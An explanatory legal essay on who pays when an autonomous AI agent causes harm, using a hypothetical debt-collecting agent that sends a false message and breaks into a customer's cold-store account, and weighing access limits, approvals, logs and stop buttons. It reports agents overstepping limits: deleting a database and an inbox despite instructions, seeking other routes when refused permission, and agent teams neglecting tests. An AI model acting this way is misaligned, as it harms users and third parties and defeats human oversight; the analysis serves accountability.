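AI agents most resemble Autopilot when they ask for approval at each step. Like the driver, the user is nominally in charge but rarely needs to intervene, so her attention fades. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, for example, approved nearly all of its requests. If one of those approvals leads to a disaster, the developer can point to the user's click, much as Tesla pointed to McGee's foot on the accelerator. A court that considered only the click would overlook a foreseeable weakness in the design.

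An employee whose only task is to approve an agent's work is even more exposed. Suppose Dana's company had hired a junior clerk to check 300 of the agent's proposed steps an hour, without explaining what any of them could do. The clerk would be in much the same position as Vasquez, except that he would have 12 seconds to judge each step and might not recognise a dangerous one.

The comparison fails for a user like Dana who gives an agent a job and leaves. Traffic law required McGee to watch the road, and Tesla instructed him to in its manual. No general rule requires a wholesaler to watch her software collect a debt, and the product's main attraction is that she doesn't have to. Telling a jury that she wasn't watching would therefore prove little.

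An absent user might not have prevented the harm even if she had been watching. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took about nine seconds. McGee had slightly longer than that to see the stop sign, and a stop sign is much easier to recognise than a harmful command. The useful evidence against an absent user is therefore what she did before she left, such as the access she granted and the settings she chose.

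### Liability by level of autonomy

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes moving liability from the user to the developer as agents become more autonomous. The idea comes from Britain's immunity for the user-in-charge of a self-driving car. The brief sorts agents into five levels by how general their tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how they act, and what outside tools they can access.

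At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user would bear most of the liability. At level 5, it acts with hardly any human intervention, and the developer would bear more. The brief is inconsistent about where liability starts to shift to the developer, which is level 3 in its summary but level 4 in a later passage. "Developer" here includes the firms that build the underlying model and the software around it. These firms would often be jointly responsible, so that a victim need not work out which of them made the mistake.

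Dana's agent would probably be at level 4 or 5, since it chose its own methods and could reach the open internet. But Interface would still leave her with some liability, because otherwise she would have less reason to take care. It also notes that Britain authorises self-driving cars before release but nobody does the same for agents, so users still have to choose one carefully.

A more practical difficulty is that the level depends partly on settings. The same product might be level 3 with approval prompts and level 5 without them, and Dana can change it with a click. A developer could also add prompts that it knows users will approve without reading, call the product level 3 and leave users with most of the liability. Interface hopes the scheme would encourage developers to build better controls, but it would only if courts considered whether a control worked and not just whether it existed.

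*Benavides* shows why a court should not rely on the level alone. Engineers classify Autopilot as level 2 on their scale for cars, which means the driver must supervise it constantly. The jury put most of the fault on the driver, as such a scheme would suggest, but it could also blame Tesla for designing a level 2 system that made supervision less likely. An agent's level is useful evidence of what each party could control, but it doesn't show what a party actually did, such as leaving a folder of passwords within the agent's reach.

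### Who pays the $80,000

Suppose Dana got her agent through an accounting platform, which is the deployer, and the platform gave the agent access to all her files by default. The customer proves that Dana, the platform and the developer were all careless. A jury assigns 40 per cent of the fault to Dana, 20 per cent to the platform and 40 per cent to the developer, so their shares of the $80,000 are $32,000, $16,000 and $32,000. The agent gets no share because it is not a person. The developer then turns out to be insolvent.

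Under several-only liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The customer collects $48,000 from Dana and the platform and loses the other $32,000. Dana would have a strong incentive to blame the missing developer, because each percentage point of fault she shifted to it would save her $800 and cost the customer the same amount.

Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the whole $80,000 from any one of the defendants. If he chooses Dana, she must pay him and can then seek contribution from the others, which is repayment of what she paid beyond her own share. She can recover at least $16,000 from the platform. Some American states would also make the platform split the developer's unpaid $32,000 with her in proportion to fault. Since Dana's fault was twice the platform's, she would bear $21,333 and the platform $10,667.

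| Rule, with the developer unable to pay | Customer recovers | Dana bears | Platform bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several only | $48,000 | $32,000 | $16,000 |
| Joint and several, platform repays only its own share | $80,000 | $64,000 | $16,000 |
| Joint and several, missing share divided by fault | $80,000 | $53,333 | $26,667 |
| Joint and several, platform cannot pay either | $80,000 | $80,000 | $0 |

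The best-known example used to criticise joint and several liability is *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987). A woman was driving a small car on a ride at Disney World when her fiancé rammed her from behind. The jury put 85 per cent of the fault on him, 14 per cent on her and 1 per cent on Disney. The Florida Supreme Court upheld a judgment that made Disney pay 86 per cent of her damages, its own share plus the fiancé's. Florida has since abolished the rule for most negligence claims, which is why Tesla owed only a third of the compensation in *Benavides*.

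England keeps joint and several liability, so Dana's customer could recover the full damages from her there. In the United States, the rule varies by state. California keeps it for financial losses such as spoiled stock, but not for pain and suffering. Texas generally applies it only to a defendant who bears more than half the fault, and nobody in this example does.

The customer's own carelessness can also reduce what he recovers. If the jury assigned him 10 per cent of the fault because he had left an old password working, he could claim no more than $72,000 in most states. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, which still follow the older rule of contributory negligence, he might recover nothing.

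If the developer can't pay its share of the damages, either Dana or the customer has to bear it. There is a decent argument for choosing Dana, because she was careless and the customer was not. The argument is weaker when her share of the fault is tiny. A consumer who was 2 per cent at fault could lose her savings because a developer had gone bankrupt, which is close to what Elish feared.

### Indemnity clauses

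A contract can change who finally pays. Terms of service may require a user to indemnify the developer, which means covering its losses, against claims by third parties. Suppose Dana accepted such a clause and the developer is solvent. The developer pays the customer its $32,000 share and recovers that amount from Dana. She then bears $64,000, although the jury put only 40 per cent of the fault on her. If the platform's terms contain the same clause, she bears all $80,000.

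The customer can still sue the developer, and if Dana cannot pay, the developer has to bear its own share after all.

Courts do not enforce every indemnity. American judges usually require clear wording before they make one party pay for another's carelessness, and some refuse if the terms are grossly unfair. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents unfair terms from binding consumers, but Dana gets less help because she is a business. In *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987), a firm hired an excavator with its driver, whose carelessness killed a man. The man's widow recovered damages from the excavator's owner, and a clause in the hire contract entitled the owner to recover the money from the firm. The Court of Appeal enforced that clause because the legislation on unfair terms protected the victim's claim, and the widow had already won hers.

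A business can try to negotiate a developer's terms, but Interface notes that firms deploying AI often have too little bargaining power to resist them. Dana, who clicked "accept", had no bargaining power. The terms may also cap what the developer owes her, for instance at the fees she paid in the past year. If she had paid the customer the full $80,000 and asked the developer for contribution, a developer that charged her $20 a month might offer $240 under such a cap. Whether the cap covers contribution claims would depend on its wording.

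These clauses could undo a law that made developers strictly liable. The customer would collect from the developer without proving that anyone was careless, and the developer would then collect from Dana. Legislators who want developers to bear the loss would also have to stop them from recovering it from their users.

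## What the causation rules imply for overseeing agents

Dana cannot rewrite the developer's terms, but she can decide how the agent works before she starts it. She could narrow its access, write down the limits of the task, require her approval for some actions, keep complete logs, and set up a way to stop the agent and undo what it did. Each precaution affects both the chance of harm and her legal position, but it may not improve both. It may make her look careful while barely reducing the danger, or reduce the danger but also produce evidence against her.

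### Narrow access

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's guidance for firms that deploy agents, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is what its tools and permissions let it do, and autonomy is its freedom to decide how to reach a goal. Dana wanted the agent to have autonomy but didn't need most of its action-space. An agent that could only read one invoice and write to one address could still have decided how to ask for money.

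Narrow access also means fewer interruptions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that confining its coding agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off working area, cut approval prompts by 84 per cent. This works only if somebody has set up the sandbox correctly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents look for another path when a user refuses them permission, and can exceed the task while respecting every permission. Dana therefore has to consider what the agent could do with all the access she leaves it, not just whether she has moved the password folder.

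This is her best evidence on breach. It also helps her on foreseeability, because a break-in through a flaw she had never heard of is much harder to anticipate than one that uses a password she left lying around. Someone who sees a risk and takes a sensible precaution has done what negligence law requires, so she has an answer if the customer's lawyer argues that locking the folder away proves she expected trouble. She should also feel free to tighten access after a first accident, since American federal courts do not admit later precautions as proof of earlier carelessness.

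Whether the agent's acts are attributed to the user depends on the theory. Whatever the agent does is still her act if it is viewed as her instrument, but if it is viewed as her employee, giving it narrow access helps to define a narrow job.

### Written limits

An instruction takes almost no effort to add, but it is a weaker barrier than a permission enforced by the surrounding software, because the model may not follow it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

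Yan also tested what people do when they can set limits that the software enforces. In August 2026, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The "never" rules blocked everything they covered, but the "ask" rules left the decision for later, and people then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions put to them. This group stopped about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, while people who set no rules and decided on every action as it came up stopped about 60 per cent.

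A limit is therefore most useful when it settles a decision in advance. "Never use a password I haven't given you for this job" does this if the software enforces it, while "check with me if you're unsure" leaves the decision for later.

Written limits are modest evidence that Dana took care and better evidence that she did not intend the harm. They can count against her on foreseeability. If she wrote "never contact third parties" but left the agent able to email anyone, she had evidently thought of the danger and relied on a weak safeguard. On attribution, giving the agent a narrow job, such as drafting reminders, protects her better than giving it a list of prohibitions. Clear limits also help her case against the developer, since an agent that disobeys a plain instruction is easier to call defective than one that fills a gap in a vague instruction.

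### Whether approval works

The 34 people in Yan's study who decided on every action allowed 96 of 238 unrequested acts, or 40 per cent. Thirty of those were phone calls to an airport to confirm a flight, which few travellers would mind, but the rate without the calls is still about a third. Twelve people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages. No real accounts were at stake, and participants spent little more than two minutes on their decisions, so people may be more careful with their own accounts. But participants in every group reported high control, which is a reason to be cautious about a user's testimony that she was supervising properly.

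Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The company's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product that contains this check, so outside replication would be welcome. Still, the decline fits *Let the Agent Do It?*, in which practitioners admitted to clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Under the Hand formula, a check that prevents 5 per cent of an $800 expected loss is worth $40, while one that prevents 89 per cent is worth $712.

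Many users no longer approve an agent's steps. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start with permission prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent run everything without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge, for example by showing a command without its effect on the files.

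Users who let an agent run can still be supervising it. Anthropic's February study found that experienced users interrupted its coding agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for newcomers, although they also approved more actions automatically. The company concludes that requiring a human to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the evidence on approval supports it. The finding does little to help Dana, because she had gone back to work and was not watching for when to interrupt.

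People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of the plans its agent presents, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users probably reject some plans as a matter of taste, so the difference does not measure safety, but it suggests that people read plans. A user may also need to approve very little, because Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of nearly a million sampled agent actions were irreversible. The share would be higher for a debt-collecting agent, because the study gives emailing a customer as its example of an irreversible action.

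Of the five measures, approval is the most likely to leave a user worse off. Suppose a prompt had asked Dana whether the agent could log in to the building-control account, and she had clicked "yes" as she had to the previous 40 prompts. The login would no longer be an unspecified act, and she could hardly call it unforeseeable. A court might well treat it as authorised, although her click had done almost nothing to reduce the danger. Her own approval would have put her in the moral crumple zone. Approval is good evidence of care only if the user could realistically have said no, which requires few prompts, a plain description of the consequences and enough time to think.

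### Agents that check one another

A user who knows she will get tired might ask other agents to do the checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same jobs. The team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One job was to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but the researchers had designed the job so that no program could do both.

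With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they noticed that it would miss patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists use when bystanders each leave an emergency to the others. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents on this job.

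Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with power to change anything, and have the manager write a safety specification. The evidence has limits. On a second job, building a news recommender, the same model's gap was only 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of it. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models.

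A firm that runs a team of agents should therefore not expect a court to give it much credit merely because some of the agents were reviewing the others. Likewise, if ten salespeople share an agent and each assumes that somebody else reads its log, nobody is supervising it. Their employer would do better to name one person who reads the log and can switch the agent off.

### Logs

A log of an agent's actions can help prevent a repeat accident, but only if someone reads it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20 per cent of the developers it studied logged or audited their agents' actions. It suggests that teams should treat code review and action approval as separate checks, and should record agents' actions and review them alongside code changes.

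In court, a log can help either side. It might show that the agent used the password after Dana had forbidden it, which would strengthen her claim against the developer. It might also contain a warning that she ignored. After a first incident, it shows when she could have learned of the danger. It can also connect the shutdown to the invoice or show that some other program was responsible.

Having no log is not necessarily safer. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a case about hearing loss aboard ship, the employer had failed to measure the noise. The English Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty makes evidence hard to obtain risks adverse findings. If reasonable care required Dana to keep a log, she could not expect to benefit from its absence. *Acting with AI* would likewise let courts draw conclusions against whichever firm controlled the recording, so if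 the product offered no log, its absence should count most against the developer.

### Stopping and undoing

A stop button limits a loss only if somebody can press it in time. It would have been useless at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds, but the hosting company could still restore the data. Acts with effects outside a computer are harder to undo. Nobody can safely refreeze thawed stock or take back an email that a client has read. A delay can sometimes help in these cases. If Dana's mail program held the agent's messages for an hour, she could delete a false one before anybody saw it. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends that permission prompts show whether an act can be reversed, so that users know which prompts deserve attention.

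Once Dana learns that something is wrong, the law requires her to act. Under section 39 of the Restatement, a person whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to reduce it, even if that conduct was not careless. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to the next room and went back to sleep. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the fire, however innocently, and then done nothing about it.

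Suppose an alert told Dana at noon that the agent had switched off the cold store, and she finished her lunch before doing anything. A closed store stays cold for a while, so she might have saved the stock by ringing the customer. Her own delay is the careless act, so for any stock she could have saved, it no longer matters whether the agent's login was foreseeable or whose choice it was. She should ring the customer rather than log in to switch the refrigeration back on, because that would mean knowingly entering his system without permission.

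### Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard

*Acting with AI* makes several of these measures a standard of care for the product itself. An agent would meet the "Reasonable Agent" standard if its interface and architecture enforced the norms people follow when they plan together. Yao takes these norms from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act jointly when they intend to do something together, their plans fit together, they respond to one another, they stay committed, and they all know this. Yao claims only that users tend to treat software as though it had such intentions.

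Yao addresses the four-part standard mainly to developers and assigns only the logging to whichever firm controls it, so the table's last column partly reflects how the work would divide in practice.

| Part | What it requires | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint verification gates | The agent describes any act that is irreversible, financially significant, legally consequential or likely to affect outsiders, and waits for confirmation | The developer builds the gate, the deployer configures it and the user answers |
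| Epistemic transparency | When somebody may rely on the agent's advice, the interface shows its confidence, sources, uncertainties and the limits of its training | The developer provides the information and the user takes it into account |
| Runtime grounding | The agent checks periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, for example through renewed permissions, outside checks or a cap on its actions | The developer builds the checks, the deployer sets them and the user renews permissions |
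| Forensic logging | Tamper-evident records cover prompts, actions, approvals, permissions, the system's state and the grounding checks | The developer or deployer that controls the recording |

A verification gate would have stopped Dana's agent before the false message and again before the login, provided she read each request. Yao concedes that users may get used to such gates, and the evidence on approval suggests that many will.

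Yao would increase a user's share of the fault if she knowingly switched to an autonomous mode after the product had given her a meaningful way to review its actions. This consent would have limits, since permission to send replies, for example, is not permission to invent defamatory claims about a stranger. It also cannot bind Dana's customer, because he agreed to nothing. It therefore affects how Dana and the developer divide the loss, not whether he recovers it.

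The word "knowingly" is becoming harder to apply. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automatic review, already the default on most of its coding plans, would also become the default in most Claude apps. A user who never opened the settings has not knowingly relaxed her oversight. If the automated check fails, the developer's choice of default deserves more scrutiny than her conduct.

### Duties in Europe and guidance in Singapore

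The EU AI Act will make some oversight compulsory for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous, they must suspend its use and tell the developer and the authorities. Under the Act, anybody who uses an AI system in the course of business is a deployer, so Dana's company is one even if she is the only person who uses the agent.

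None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include both articles. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. COBALT notes that the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. They generally require a system that deals directly with people to disclose that it is AI.

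Even in December 2027, Dana would probably owe no duty of oversight under the Act, because collecting a trade debt is not on its list of high-risk uses. She would owe one if she used the same agent to screen job applicants. The Act does not itself give victims a claim for damages, but a national court could treat a breach of Article 26 as evidence of carelessness.

Singapore's framework is not binding, and the ministry's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance to organisations. The current version, from May 2026, asks firms to limit risks before they deploy an agent, make named people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and help users act responsibly. IMDA accepts that nobody can continuously watch every agent at scale, so it recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such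 as before irreversible acts. The law firm Withers notes that, under the framework, approval requests should give context and be easy to digest.

The most useful idea in IMDA's framework is that firms should audit human oversight as well as the agent. It suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. If reviewers approved nearly everything within a second, the firm would learn that its approval process was worthless. A claimant's lawyer could then ask why the firm kept using it, which gives a cynical firm a reason not to track these figures.

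### Users who would rather not know

Logs create the same temptation, because they can prove what a user knew. She may also approve requests without reading them so that she can say she supervised the agent, or keep her goals vague so that no harmful step looks like something she ordered.

American law answers part of this with the rule on wilful blindness, which the Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). SEB held an American patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. A Hong Kong firm owned by Global-Tech copied an SEB fryer it had bought abroad, which had no American patent markings. The firm then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him about the copying. It was liable only if it knew that the sales it encouraged infringed a patent.

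The Court held that deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge if the defendant believed that a fact very probably existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. English law has a similar rule. In *Manifest Shipping v Uni-Polaris* (2001), the House of Lords required a suspicion of specific facts and a deliberate decision not to confirm them.

Suppose Dana's log showed that the agent had broken into the accounts of her last three debtors, and she switched the log off before starting on the fourth. A court could treat her as knowing about the fourth break-in while it was happening. But if the log had shown one break-in among 200 invoices, she would not have believed another was highly probable, and she would be reckless at most. If she had never switched the log on, she would have taken no deliberate step to avoid finding out.

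The rule is even less effective against careless approval, because a tired user who clicks "yes" is usually not trying to avoid a fact she suspects. Under the agency Restatement, which fits this case better, a person who adopts someone else's act without knowing the material facts is not bound by it, unless she was aware that she didn't know them. Courts could apply the same idea to a user who knows she hasn't read the prompt, although they would have to extend it from human representatives to software.

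Vague goals may protect a user in a criminal court, where the prosecutor has to prove what she wanted or knew, but they tend to increase her risk of liability in tort. "Get it paid" allows a wider range of steps than "send him two polite reminders", so a reasonable user has more to guard against, and the agent's job is broader under the employee rule.

Negligence covers most of what wilful blindness misses, because the customer only has to prove what Dana should have known. Deleting a log is also riskier than never keeping one. If a party destroys electronic records it should have preserved, and does so to deprive the other side of them, an American federal court can tell the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to that party. It would help if products kept logs by default, because a user who turned logging off would then have to explain why.

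### Dana's invoice with the five measures

Suppose Dana starts again. She lets the agent read only the invoice and the correspondence about it, limits its outgoing mail to the customer's address and moves the password folder out of its reach. She tells it to send polite reminders, say nothing about the customer's finances, use no account but hers and report back if the customer disputes the debt. She approves each email and any new login. The product keeps a log, which she reads at the end of the day. It also holds outgoing mail for an hour, alerts her if the agent tries to enter an unfamiliar system and lets her use her phone to shut it off.

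| Measure | False message to the customer's clients | Shutdown of the cold store |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow access | Stops it, because the agent can write only to the customer | Stops the login with the old password |
| Written limits | Make it less likely | Make it less likely |
| Approval | Probably stops it, if she reads the email | May stop it, if the prompt says whose account it is |
| Complete log | Reveals it afterwards | Reveals it afterwards, perhaps too late for the stock |
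| Stop and undo | The delay lets her delete it | An alert may let her stop the login or warn the customer in time |

Moving the folder and restricting the mail provide most of the protection, and neither depends on Dana's attention. She approves only a few emails per invoice, so she can read them all.

If the agent still got into the cold store through an unknown flaw in the building's software, she would probably not be liable in negligence, because she took reasonable care and had no particular reason to expect the break-in. The case for prosecuting her would be even weaker. She would be liable for stock she could have saved if she had not ignored the alert, and for a harmful email she carelessly approved. An false claim that the customer was insolvent would not normally defame him if only he received it, because defamation requires someone else to read it.

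Dana could still have to pay if a court extended employers' liability to AI agents. The indemnity clause in her contract with the developer would also still apply, so if the customer recovered his $80,000 from the developer, she could owe the developer that amount even though she was not liable to the customer in negligence.
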